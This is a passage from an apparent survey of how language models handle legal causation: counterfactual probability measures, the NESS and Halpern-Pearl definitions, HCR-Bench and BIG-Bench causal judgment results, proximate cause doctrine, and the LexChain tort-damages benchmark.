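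*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) introduced this approach with GPT-2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. In its simplest problem, the "cause" is that a number is divisible by 3 and the "effect" is that it is divisible by 6. The true probability of necessity is 1, because every number divisible by 6 is also divisible by 3. The true probability of sufficiency is 0.5, because half of the numbers not divisible by 3 are even. González and Nori asked the models about every number from 1 to 400, then asked again, telling them to suppose that the number was divisible by 3. GPT-4's answers implied a probability of necessity of 0.984 and a probability of sufficiency of 0.505. GPT-3.5 Turbo made almost no mistakes on the direct questions but got more than a quarter of the counterfactual ones wrong.

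No model matched both true values on the other two main problems, which were about whether three numbers have an even sum and whether a division of sweets makes a party happy. All three models are now several generations old. The divisibility problem is also an odd test of causal reasoning, because nothing could make 10 divisible by 3.

The study's more lasting lesson is that a few wrong answers can badly distort the result. González and Nori used a version of the formula that allows for confounding:

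probability of necessity = (actual rate of the effect − its rate if the cause were always absent) / share of cases with both cause and effect

About 16.5% of the numbers up to 400 are divisible by 6, and all of those are divisible by 3, so the true value is (16.5 − 0)/16.5 = 1. If a model wrongly says that 5% of numbers would be divisible by 6 without being divisible by 3, the result falls to (16.5 − 5)/16.5 = 0.70. When the researchers randomly changed 5% of the correct counterfactual answers, their estimates varied between 0.5 and 0.9. When they changed 20%, the estimates became negative, which is impossible for a probability.

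The probability of necessity is even more sensitive to a model's errors when the harm is rare. If a model wrongly said that ten more of the 1,000 exposed workers would have fallen ill without the solvent, the but-for rate would rise from 10 to 20 per 1,000. That would cut the probability of necessity from 0.67 to 0.33 and change the outcome of the case, even though the model had answered 99% of the questions correctly.

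### Correct averages with wrong answers inside them

Errors can also cancel out. The solvent caused 20 of the 30 workers' illnesses. Suppose a model wrongly attributes the other 10 to the solvent and wrongly attributes 10 of the 20 to something else. The model is wrong about 20 of the 30 workers, but its probability of necessity is still correct at 0.67 because it attributes 20 of the 30 illnesses to the solvent.

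*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore checks each case separately. Its necessity inconsistency rate is the share of cases that the model's answers put in the wrong one of three groups: the cause was necessary for the effect, both occurred but the cause was not necessary, or the question doesn't arise because the cause or the effect was absent. A sufficiency inconsistency rate works the same way for cases where neither the cause nor the effect occurred. The average must be correct if the necessity inconsistency rate is zero, but it can also be correct when that rate is high.

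The researchers tested Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, on a simplified problem about breast-cancer treatment. The model put 20.6% of cases in the wrong group for necessity and 4.3% for sufficiency. These percentages are of all cases, including those where the question did not arise, so the error rate among people who could bring a claim could be considerably higher.

Further training helped when it covered the relationship being tested. After training on both factual and counterfactual examples, the model's necessity rate fell to 0.85%. In a separate puzzle about sweets at a party, training on only one kind of question reduced errors of that kind but did not improve the model's judgments of sufficiency, which required correct answers to both kinds of question about the same case. Asking both questions in one conversation and rewarding the model based on the pair of answers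 improved all three measures on the puzzle.

The improvement did not always carry over to other effects of the same cause. After training on a different effect in the breast-cancer problem, the model had a necessity rate on the original effect of 25.8% with one training method and 70.6% with the paired-answer method, both worse than with no extra training. By analogy, showing that a model can judge whether a solvent caused kidney disease would be poor evidence that it can judge whether the same solvent caused asthma.

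*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) measured the same two rates for a wider range of models, using 50 school mathematics questions. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did best, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Llama models with 8 billion parameters did worst.

### Longer chains of cause and effect

Harm often reaches a claimant through several steps. For example, a burst pipe closes a factory, the closure delays an order, and the factory loses a customer because of the delay. In *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could combine such steps, and whether their answers about a whole chain were consistent with their answers about its parts.

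They measured the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient, meaning that the effect would happen with the cause and would not happen without it. For the solvent this is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. These probabilities can be multiplied along a chain. Suppose that in 50% of cases a factory would close if a pipe burst but not otherwise, and that in 40% of cases a customer would leave if the factory closed but not otherwise. Then in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of cases, the customer would leave if the pipe burst but not otherwise. The multiplication is valid only if the pipe affects the customer only through the closure, no hidden factor confounds the steps, and no cause ever prevents its effect.

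The test used one problem, a word problem about a party. Each guest is happy if they receive enough sweets or if certain other guests are happy, so one guest's happiness can spread to others. The researchers asked whether a particular guest was happy, then asked again after setting another guest's mood. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, a mathematical version of Llama 3.1, Phi-3 mini, GPT-4o and o1, and calculated 1,000 estimates of each probability from each model's answers. A model's reasoning counted as valid for a probability if at least 90% of the estimates were within 10% of the true value. It counted as consistent if, by the same standard, its direct estimate for the whole chain matched the product of its estimates for the parts.

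This gives four possible types of reasoner:

- **Valid and consistent.** Only o1 achieved this.
- **Valid but inconsistent.** GPT-4o came close when the prompt included two worked examples. Its estimates for the separate parts were valid more than 77% of the time on average, and the products of those estimates more than 95% of the time. But its direct estimate for the whole chain was never valid.
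- **Invalid but consistent.** A model that doubled every probability for the whole chain, however it reached it, would be of this type. None of the seven was.
- **Invalid and inconsistent.** All the other models were of this type, as was GPT-4o without the worked examples.

GPT-4o's results suggest that a practical remedy is to ask a model about each link separately and multiply the answers outside the model. This works only if the links meet the conditions for multiplying. For example, if the burst pipe also damaged the customer's own stock, multiplying would leave out part of the pipe's effect.

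For most of the models, average error rose steadily as more steps separated cause and effect. With worked examples, GPT-4o's error did not rise steadily, but it was still more than ten times as high with six intermediate steps as with three. o1 was the only model whose error did not grow with the number of steps.

Maasch and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is that early mistakes carry forward. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each link right, independently of the others, it would get a chain of three links entirely right 86% of the time and a chain of seven 70% of the time. GPT-4o also sometimes left out one of the causes it had been given, drew a conclusion that did not follow, or worked through part of the chain and ignored the rest without explanation. Some of the Llama models' errors were arithmetic mistakes.

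The researchers meant this to demonstrate their method, and a single puzzle can't show how models differ in general. It is also weak evidence about the reasoning models of 2026, which are all much newer than o1.

### From a group to one claimant

Even when calculated correctly, 0.67 describes the 30 sick workers as a group. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 exposed workers handled the solvent daily and 25 of them got sick, while the other 500 only walked past it and 5 got sick. The second group's rate is 10 per 1,000, the same as with no exposure. If the formula's assumptions hold within each group, the probability of necessity is 0.8 for the sick workers who handled the solvent and zero for those who only walked past it. A model that gives 0.67 for both has done the arithmetic correctly but leaves out the most important fact about the claimant, which is whether they handled the solvent.

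Dividing the group further does not always help, because each added detail, such as age, smoking or family history, leaves fewer comparable people and makes the rate less certain. The expert has to decide which details matter medically, because the formula does not determine which ones to include.

The choice matters more under the all-or-nothing standard. If a court applied the doubled-risk rule to the overall rates alone, all 30 workers would receive full damages, including the 10 who would have been ill anyway. If 15 workers were ill instead of 30, and 10 would have been ill anyway, none would receive damages, although the solvent had caused 5 of the illnesses. A model could match the court's decision in all of these cases without identifying which workers the solvent had harmed.

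## Cases with more than one sufficient cause

Suppose two people carelessly start separate fires on opposite sides of a house. The fires reach it at the same moment, and either one would have burned it down. If either person had been careful, the other's fire would still have destroyed the house, so neither fire passes the but-for test. A court that applied the test strictly would hold neither person liable. This is a case of overdetermination, and better statistics can't change the result because the probability of necessity is zero for each fire.

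The test also fails in cases of pre-emption, where one cause acts before another can. A man drinks poisoned tea that will kill him within the hour, but ten minutes later somebody else shoots him dead. The shot killed him, yet he would have died that day without it. Describing the harm as "death at 9.10" instead of "death" gives the right answer here, but it doesn't help with fires that arrive together, and it makes trivial things count as causes, such as a breeze that brings a fire to the house one second early.

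Ordinary claims can easily involve more than one sufficient cause. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, describe two factories that discharge waste into a lake above a village. Either discharge alone would make the water too dirty for the village's treatment plant. If both factories start up at the same time, the loss of drinking water is overdetermined, but if one starts a few hours earlier, it pre-empts the other.

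### The necessary element of a sufficient set

The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, proposed a different test, called the necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) explains that an event is a cause under this test if it belongs to a set of events that all occurred and were together enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without that event. The harm may also have had other sufficient causes outside the set.

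The first fire, the dry timber and the absence of anyone to put the fire out form a set of conditions that was enough to destroy the house. Without the fire, the rest of the set is not enough, so under the test the first fire is a cause. The same reasoning, with the second fire in place of the first, shows that the second is a cause too.

The shooting is a harder case, in which a man drinks a fatal dose of poison but is shot dead before it takes effect. The shot is a cause because it belongs to a set of conditions sufficient for his death. The poison seems to belong to one too, since drinking a fatal dose is normally enough to kill someone. The natural answer is that poison kills only someone who is still alive when it takes effect. A sufficient set that included the poison would also have to include the man being alive at that point, and he was not, so the poison is not a cause.

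Halpern objects that the test depends on the word "sufficient" without defining it. To see that the poison's set was incomplete, we already had to know how the man died. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) tries to fill this gap by defining sufficiency in terms of causal laws. For example, a rule that the house burns if either fire reaches it contains exactly two laws, one for each fire.

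### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but let people apply it under different circumstances. Their definition starts from a structural causal model and has three conditions. The cause and the harm must both have happened. The harm must depend on the cause under some permitted setting of the other facts. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous, so if dropping a match caused a fire, "dropping a match and sneezing" does not count as a cause.

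The 2005 version of the definition lets us suppose that the second fire never started. The house would then have burned with the first fire and survived without it, so the first fire is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. Without some restriction, we could also suppose that nobody fired the shot and conclude that the poison caused the man's death. The definition therefore requires the cause to produce the harm even when we set facts on the path from the cause to the harm to what they actually were. The poison never actually took effect. If nobody fires the shot and the poison still has no effect, the man lives, so the poison fails the test.

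Halpern's simpler version, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), lets us hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. To test whether the shot caused the death, we hold fixed the fact that the poison did not kill the man and remove the shot. He survives, so the shot is a cause. If we remove the poison instead, the bullet still kills him whatever else we hold fixed, so the poison is not a cause.

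The result is slightly different for the two fires. Removing one fire never saves the house, because the other really was burning, but removing both does. The cause is therefore the pair, and each fire is part of a cause. According to Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Halpern has suggested treating "part of a cause" as meaning the same as "cause". Each fire would then be a cause, which is the answer most people expect.

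Beckers also proves that the 2015 definition is equivalent to one way of making NESS precise, but prefers a different definition. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed dozens, and the dispute continues. In some cases the definitions give different results. Suppose a sergeant and a major both order soldiers to march, and the soldiers would obey the major if the orders conflicted. The sergeant's order is a cause under the 2005 definition but not under the 2015 one.

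The answer also depends on which facts the causal model includes. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, show that the model needs a fact that differs depending on which cause was at work. If it records only that somebody poisoned the man, somebody shot him and he died, the poison and the shot have identical roles in it. Lawyers supply the missing fact through evidence, such as the side on which a bullet entered. A language model that receives a summary without the post-mortem findings can't tell pre-emption from overdetermination, so it should ask for them.

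The choice of definition can decide a case when the facts are uncertain. Halpern describes someone who knows that lightning struck a forest and considers three accounts of the fire equally likely: an arsonist never dropped a match, the match and the lightning were each enough to start the fire, or the fire needed both. Under the 2005 definition, the match is a cause in the last two accounts, so the probability that it caused the fire is 2/3. It is a but-for cause only in the third, so the probability under that test is 1/3. A court applying a more-likely-than-not standard would therefore find causation under the 2005 definition but not under the but-for test.

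Halpern and Hana Chockler added a "degree of responsibility", equal to 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts we must change before the harm depends on the cause. Each of the two fires scores 1/2, because we have to remove the other one. If the timber had been so wet that it took both fires to burn it, each would score 1. The scores can add up to more than 1, so they don't determine how to divide the damages.

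Identifying the cause of death also does not settle the amount of the loss. Without the shot, the man would have lived less than an hour longer, and without the poison, he would have died at exactly the same time. A court that compared the real world with each of these but-for worlds separately would find almost no lost earnings in either comparison, even though two people had each done something fatal. A language model could correctly name the shot as the cause of death and still reach this strange result.

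### Why people pick out the abnormal cause

People usually name only one or two of a harm's many but-for causes. A match would not have burned the house without oxygen, but people say the match caused the fire. Halpern and Hitchcock quote Hart and Honoré's observation that naming oxygen as the cause makes sense only if its presence was abnormal. Halpern and Hitchcock's own example is a commuter who leaves work at the usual time and arrives ten minutes late because of unusually bad traffic. Leaving ten minutes earlier would also have prevented the delay, but people blame the traffic.

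One explanation is that people look for a cause by imagining how the outcome could have been avoided, and they more readily imagine changing something exceptional than something routine. Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) built this into the formal definition by counting an imagined situation only if it is at least as normal as what really happened.

"Normal" can mean statistically common, but it can also mean permitted or expected. Experiments show that people's moral beliefs affect their judgments about causation, even when they agree on how the events were connected. A desire to blame somebody may also affect these judgments. What seems abnormal also depends on the observer. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a traffic engineer who blames a crash on bad road design and a sociologist who blames it on the pub where the driver got drunk.

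In law, rule-breaking usually bears on whether the defendant's conduct was wrongful, which is a separate question from causation. A language model that says an act was not a but-for cause merely because the act broke no rule has confused the two questions.

### Early tests on short stories

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested GPT models on short stories of this kind. GPT-4 identified necessary and sufficient causes with an average accuracy of over 80%. They also reported strong results on CRASS, a set of counterfactual questions, but each question typically changes a single premise, as Zhao, Yan and Hu point out in their 2026 survey, *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*. They also report that models that do well on short yes-or-no questions do much worse when judging how strongly each of several causes contributed to an event in a longer text.

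The other early test was the causal judgment task in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which earlier models had done poorly. The task has 187 stories with yes-or-no questions. About three quarters ask whether somebody or something caused an outcome, and the rest ask whether a person acted intentionally. The correct answer is the one most people gave in psychology experiments. The average human rater scored 69.6% and the best scored 100%. GPT-4 scored 68.2% when its prompt included worked examples.

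The average human score is low partly because the task counts the majority answer as correct even when people split 51 to 49. On a question that close, nearly half of the raters will be marked wrong, however carefully they think.

### HCR-Reasoner and HCR-Bench

In *AC-REASON*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) introduced a larger test and a method for answering it, which they later renamed HCR-Bench and HCR-Reasoner. To build the test, they removed the questions about intention and other unsuitable cases from the BIG-Bench task, which left 133 stories. They annotated each by hand and used language models to write new versions, for a total of 1,093 cases.

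HCR-Reasoner works in three stages. First, the language model lists the possible causes and the outcome, and records which events happened and in what order. Next, it answers five questions about each possible cause. Was it necessary? Was it sufficient? Was it an actual cause under the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition? Did it break a norm? Did somebody act knowing that harm was foreseeable? In the third stage, a fixed set of rules turns these answers into a yes or no:

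- An event that was both necessary and sufficient is a cause.
- An event that was neither sufficient nor an actual cause is not.
- If an event was sufficient but not necessary, the rules compare it with any others like it. Timing decides between events that happened at different times. If they happened together, the language model judges which was most responsible, based on norm-breaking and intention, and a tie makes all of them causes.
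- If an event was an actual cause but not sufficient, it counts if it broke a norm or somebody knowingly did harm. Otherwise it counts only if the language model judges it more responsible than every other such event, based on their order.

Under these rules, if two equally careless people started the fires, both caused the house to burn. If lightning started one, the careless person's fire might be the only one that counts as a cause under these rules, but both fires count under NESS and the Halpern-Pearl definition.

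Zhang and colleagues write that the earliest sufficient event is the cause, but their published algorithm selects the latest. Neither timing rule works in general. The later event, the shot, caused the poisoned man's death, but when two factories pollute a lake, the first to reach the threshold is the cause. The pipeline will correctly identify the shot if the model has already classified the poison as not an actual cause and so left it out of the comparison.

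Zhang and colleagues tested nine models released between 2023 and early 2025. The table shows the models' accuracy on HCR-Bench without help and after each stage.

| Model | Unaided | Events only | Events and five questions | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 65.9% | 67.6% |
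| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.2% | 58.2% | 60.8% | 65.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 58.8% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 62.3% | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 55.0% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 57.1% | 58.3% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

The full pipeline raised average accuracy from 61% to 68%, and about six of those seven points came from the final rules. Listing the events made most of the non-reasoning models slightly worse, perhaps because the models included irrelevant ones. Asking the seven non-reasoning models for step-by-step answers or giving them worked examples changed their accuracy by less than three points in either direction. Four people who each answered a sample of 100 questions averaged 65.75%.

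So most of the gain came from giving the models rules for combining their findings. The gain is weaker evidence of better causal reasoning than the scores suggest, because those rules were designed to imitate human judgments. Zhang and colleagues also used the rules to check the answers to the rewritten stories, which favours a method that applies them.

A further analysis estimated how much each of the five answers affected whether the final answer was correct. GPT-4, the most accurate model when using the pipeline, appeared to rely heavily on its answer about necessity and too little on its answer to the Halpern-Pearl question. Only Qwen2.5 72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to use the answers largely as intended.

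Later results on the BIG-Bench task come from small models, so they don't show how the best models of 2026 would do. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (Sarhan, Hegelich and colleagues, 2026) tested three. GPT-4.1 nano scored 61.5% when it answered directly and 64.7% with a method that repeatedly summarises the story and criticises the summary. With the same method, Qwen2.5 3B rose from 49.2% to 56.1%, and Llama 3.2 3B from 52.4% to 54.5%. All three said "no" too often. Even with the longer method, Qwen2.5 3B said "yes" to only 18.6% of the questions where that was the right answer.

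*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* provides some indirect evidence about a newer model, GPT-5.2, which called most counterfactual claims "conditional". The paper includes pre-emption among the problems that can make a claim invalid, but GPT-5.2's overall score doesn't show how often it recognised pre-emption.

### Reasoning or recall

The two fires and the poisoned man are famous examples. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes the example of a man who is both stabbed and poisoned as the "canonical" case of pre-emption. The training data of any large language model probably includes many discussions of such cases, along with the usual answers, so a correct answer to the standard version is poor evidence of reasoning.

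The rewritten stories in HCR-Bench allow a rough check for memorisation, because models that had memorised the originals should do worse on new versions. Without the pipeline, four of the six models tested on both sets scored between 1.0 and 3.6 percentage points lower on HCR-Bench than on the causation questions in the BIG-Bench task. GPT-4 scored 1.3 points higher and GPT-4o 3.8 points higher. This is little sign of memorisation, but the comparison is imperfect because the rewriting sometimes added distracting details or removed helpful ones, and the researchers had already discarded faulty cases.

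A stricter test would keep the wording of a famous story but change the fact that decides the answer. For example, the post-mortem might show that the poison stopped the man's heart before the bullet hit him. The correct answer would then be the poison, but a model that recalls the textbook answer will still name the shot.

### Lay judgment and the legal answer

These tests may also count legally wrong answers as correct, because their answer keys largely reflect what ordinary people say caused something. That can differ from what the law treats as a factual cause.

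In one HCR-Bench story, Tom tells two gardeners, Alex and Benni, to use only one kind of fertilizer, because mixing two can damage plants. Alex pours the chosen fertilizer into a blue can but tells Benni that it is in the green one, which contains a different chemical. Benni uses the green can, and the plants that receive both chemicals dry out. According to the answer key, Benni did not cause the plants to dry out.

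Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered yes with all three ordinary prompts, on the grounds that the plants would not have dried out without Benni's chemical. With HCR-Reasoner, it again marked Benni's action as both necessary and an actual cause, but the rules then produced a "no" because Benni had broken no norm, intended no harm and was not the most responsible. The benchmark counted Claude's original answer as a mistake, although it was correct under the but-for test. Benni may well not be liable, because following Alex's instructions was not careless, but that is a question of fault rather than factual cause.

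The two reasoning models may have done worst without help partly because a model that carefully applies the but-for test will disagree with people who excuse a blameless participant. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the task, but their results fit either explanation.

Tests based on ordinary people's judgments are useful for advising on a trial or settlement, because juries are made up of ordinary people and a lawyer needs to know how they think to predict a verdict. But the people behind the BIG-Bench answers judged short stories, while jurors hear evidence, receive legal instructions and discuss the case with one another. The yes-or-no answers also don't show whether people split 51 to 49 or agreed unanimously, which a lawyer would want to know about a group of jurors.

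The reply is much weaker for an expert report on factual cause. An expert who told the court that Benni did not cause the damage would be answering a question about fault. A better test for this work would have models judge separately whether the harm would have happened anyway, whether the event was part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm, and whether the person did anything wrong. HCR-Bench already contains annotations for necessity, sufficiency and norm-breaking, so researchers could score models on those instead of on the final yes or no.

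## Proximate cause, shares of fault and whole tort cases

Suppose a careless driver hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg. A careless doctor then sets the bone badly, which leaves her with a permanent limp. The driver is a but-for cause of the limp, because without the collision she would not have needed the doctor. Whether the driver has to pay for the limp as well as the broken leg is a question of proximate cause. If the driver and the doctor are both liable, the court may also have to decide what share each should pay.

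### Foreseeability, intervening acts and the scope of the risk

Grady (2013) explains in *Causation and Foreseeability* that American courts do not hold a negligent defendant liable for an accident that was not reasonably foreseeable. A driver, for example, can foresee that an injured pedestrian will go to hospital and that doctors sometimes make mistakes. Whether an accident counts as foreseeable depends on how we describe it. If someone leaves oil residue in a tank and lightning strikes it, the explosion is foreseeable but the lightning is not. Courts usually hold the defendant liable in such cases because a foreseeable result is enough.

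The doctor's mistake is an intervening act, one that comes after the defendant's wrong and contributes to the harm. Some intervening acts relieve the defendant of liability for what follows, but ordinary medical carelessness usually does not. *Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021) compares two American cases. In *Thompson v. Fox*, a driver fractured the plaintiff's hip and a doctor allegedly treated it carelessly. The court held that the doctor's carelessness did not relieve the driver of liability. In *Purchase v. Seelye*, a railway worker blamed the railroad for a hernia on his right side. The surgeon confused him with another patient and operated on his left side, and the court held that this mistake did relieve the railroad.

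Courts may also ask whether the harm came from the risk that made the conduct wrongful. In an Open Casebook example, a falling boulder hits a speeding car and injures a passenger. The boulder would have missed a slower car, but the driver is generally not liable because speeding is wrongful due to the risk of a crash, not falling rocks. Poor medical treatment, by contrast, is one of the ordinary risks of breaking somebody's leg.

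These approaches can conflict. Someone else's deliberate crime usually relieves a careless defendant of liability. But a hotel that leaves its safe unlocked is liable for the jewels a thief takes, because safes are locked to prevent theft.

### Fact or judgment of responsibility

Legal scholars have argued for a century about what kind of question proximate cause is. Formalists think it is a fact about how events are connected, which a court can find without making a moral judgment. Legal realists think courts first decide who ought to pay and then call that person's act the proximate cause.

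Both views have trouble with some cases. Courts have held a city liable for leaving a dangerous hole in a street when someone carelessly knocked the plaintiff into it, but not when someone pushed the plaintiff in on purpose. The physical events are almost the same, so a formalist has difficulty explaining the difference. The realist has difficulty with immunity. In some American states, a woman cannot sue her husband for negligence, so a drunk driver who runs over his wife may owe her nothing, even though nobody would deny that his driving was the proximate cause of her injuries.

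Knobe and Shapiro propose a middle position based on experiments about ordinary causal judgments. In one story, administrative assistants are allowed to take pens from a receptionist's desk and professors are not, though both usually do. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Each act was a but-for cause of the problem, but participants tended to say that only the professor caused it.

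A second experiment weakens the objection a realist could make, that the participants simply wanted to blame the professor, because its outcome was harmless and gave them no reason to blame anyone for it. A woman buys the left half of a pair of bookends, and her husband separately gets the right half from a friend. Participants thought she was less of a cause of the couple's owning the pair if her husband had stolen his half than if he had bought it. Knobe and Shapiro conclude that people first judge whether each act was abnormal, either because it was unusual or because it broke a rule. That judgment affects what they call the cause, which in turn affects whom they hold responsible.

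This would explain the pedestrian's case. The driver and the doctor were both careless, so the doctor's act was not much more abnormal than the driver's and does not displace it as a cause. If a nurse had attacked the pedestrian because he disliked her manners, his act would have been far more abnormal, and the driver would not be liable for the injuries from the attack.

The theory needs exceptions, however, because it wrongly predicts that the thief's crime will free the hotel with the unlocked safe from liability. Knobe and Shapiro suggest that people judge differently when the defendant's duty was to guard against that very crime, but they acknowledge that no study has yet tested this. They attribute some other awkward cases to courts occasionally departing from the ordinary concept for policy reasons. Such exceptions make the theory harder to refute. In *Some Doubts about Folk Jurisprudence*,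 the legal scholar Felipe Jiménez raises the more basic objection that law is an artificial and technical system, so the public's understanding of a legal concept is not the one that matters.

### When a model's answer is wrong

If the formalists are right, each question about proximate cause has a correct answer, and any other answer from a model is a mistake. If the realists are right, a model that disagrees with a court may be making a different judgment about who should pay. On Knobe and Shapiro's account, the model might interpret the events correctly but misjudge how abnormal someone's conduct was.

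Researchers can mark answers to many cases without settling this dispute. For example, an answer that ordinary medical carelessness relieves the driver who injured the patient of liability is wrong under American law. *Proximate Cause Decoded* argues that the case law is much more regular than its reputation, and that sorting cases into a few standard patterns reliably predicts decisions.

Other cases have no agreed answer. In *Henningsen v. Markowitz*, a shop illegally sold an air rifle to a 13-year-old boy. His mother hid it, but he found it six months later, and a shot from it blinded a younger child in one eye. A New York court held the shop liable, but courts elsewhere have relieved the seller of liability when a parent knew about a dangerous object and failed to keep it from the child. When no jurisdiction is specified, a fair marker should accept either answer if it is well reasoned.

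Almost nobody has tested language models on proximate cause by itself. The closest tests are the short stories in BIG-Bench Hard and HCR-Bench, where the correct answer is largely what ordinary people call the cause. Those answers are a better guide to proximate cause than to the but-for test if Knobe and Shapiro are right, but a poor guide to both if Jiménez is right.

The methods researchers have built for these stories may fail even at predicting lay judgment. Sarhan and colleagues tell the model in its prompt that ordinary people tend to pick out as the cause whatever was unusual or forbidden, including a striking deliberate choice. This rule fits the story about the pens, where both acts were necessary. But Knobe and Shapiro also describe an experiment in which either of two acts was enough. Two people enter a room at the same moment, and a detector goes off if it senses at least one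 person. Participants thought one of them was less of a cause when he had been told to stay away than when he was allowed to be there, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the rule.

A direct test could use the pedestrian's case and change only what happens at the hospital. The doctor might make an ordinary mistake, operate on the wrong leg or injure her on purpose. The driver remains a but-for cause in every version, so a model that relies on the but-for test alone would always hold the driver liable for the harm done at the hospital. A good model should do so only in the versions where courts would.

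### LexChain

*LexChain* tests models on whole tort cases, in which causation is only one step. It uses 1,000 judgments from China's public database of court decisions, covering 45 kinds of tort and excluding cases that ended on procedural grounds. The model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims. In one case, a plaintiff who had been lifting a large tree onto a tractor driven by the defendant claimed about 100,492 yuan.

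The researchers divide the work into a chain. The model first identifies the parties, the type of dispute and the relevant statutes. It then works through the elements of liability for each defendant. Next it estimates the victim's total loss and multiplies it by each defendant's share of responsibility:

compensation = total damages × defendant's share

If damages total 100,000 yuan and a defendant is 70% responsible, that defendant pays 70,000, although some legal systems instead let the victim collect the whole sum from any one of several wrongdoers. *LexChain* scores the total and the shares separately, which is useful because a model that wrongly put the total at 140,000 and the share at 50% would also arrive at 70,000.

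GPT-4o marked the answers against reference answers from the judgments and was told to allow reasonable deviations in the total. The liability mark covered who was liable, in what proportion, for what kind of remedy and on what legal grounds. Two people reviewed 300 of GPT-4o's marks, settling disagreements with a more experienced researcher, and found 94.9% of the marks correct. That figure combines all the kinds of mark, including easy ones such as whether the model had named the right plaintiff, so the marking of liability and damages may be less accurate.

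The table shows the scores with an ordinary prompt and with a prompt that set out the reasoning chain. Each score is the percentage of available marks a model earned, including partial credit, so a score of 20 does not mean that the model got 20% of cases right.

| Model | Liability, unaided | Liability, with chain | Total damages, unaided | Total damages, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.1 | 30.3 | 20.1 | 25.8 |
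| o3-mini | 18.5 | 32.8 | 17.6 | 26.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.2 | 34.2 | 19.6 | 28.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.5 | 35.2 | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.3 | 41.7 | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 26.4 | 32.5 | 22.4 | 27.6 |
| InternLM-3-8B | 17.7 | 29.7 | 16.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 18.4 | 13.5 | 14.4 |

Without help, no model earned much more than a quarter of the marks for liability or damages. Overall scores were higher, from 37 to 49, mainly because they include marks for naming the parties, which every model did well.

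The chain raised every score in the table, and DeepSeek-R1 gained most. Some of the improvement may come from presentation, because the prompt follows the same steps as the marking scheme. For example, a model that worked out a defendant's share without stating it would get more marks once prompted to state it.

Further training was less dependable. The researchers trained the three small models on reasoning chains from about 10,600 other judgments. Qwen-3-8B's score for naming the type of dispute doubled from 29.5 to 59, but its damages score rose only to 26.8, slightly below its score with the prompt alone. Llama's damages score rose to 23.5, while InternLM's fell to 11.8. Training on general legal syllogisms (a rule, the facts and a conclusion) lowered all three models' damages scores.

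The researchers also compared GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-R1's scores across the four most common kinds of case. Both did best on traffic accidents and much worse on injuries to people providing labour, where GPT-4o's overall score was below 35.

### Adding up losses and deciding which ones count

Qwen-3-8B scored 22.4 on tort damages but 91.4 on a criminal damages calculation from LawBench, an older Chinese benchmark. In the criminal task, the model reads a description of a crime and works out how much money was involved. If a thief took a phone worth 3,000 yuan and 2,000 yuan in cash, the answer is 5,000.

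Calculating damages in a tort case requires deciding which losses to allow and what share the defendant must pay, as well as adding up the amounts. Suppose the injured pedestrian claims 100,000 yuan, made up of 40,000 for hospital bills, 30,000 for lost wages, 5,000 for a broken phone and 25,000 for private nursing. The court decides that she did not need private nursing and has proved only 20,000 of the lost wages, so her total loss is 65,000. If the driver is 70% responsible, he or she pays 45,500. A model could add up the four claims correctly and still give an answer more than twice what the driver owes.

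The gap between Qwen's two scores therefore suggests that its main difficulty is deciding which losses count. But the tests also use different cases and marking methods, and a tort judgment may rely on figures not in the model's prompt. The older benchmark may also have been in the model's training data.

The other small models had smaller gaps. Llama scored 38.8 on the criminal task and 13.5 on tort damages, so it may have had trouble with the addition as well. Training provides some further evidence that the two tasks need different abilities. After training on *LexChain*'s reasoning chains, Qwen improved slightly on tort damages but fell from 91.4 to 84.4 on the criminal task, while InternLM improved on the criminal task and got worse on tort damages.

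A cleaner comparison would use two versions of the same tort case. In one, the model would have to work out the total loss, and in the other it would be given the losses the court accepted and would only have to add them up. Any difference in scores would show how much of the difficulty lies in choosing the losses.

### The limits of a court's answer

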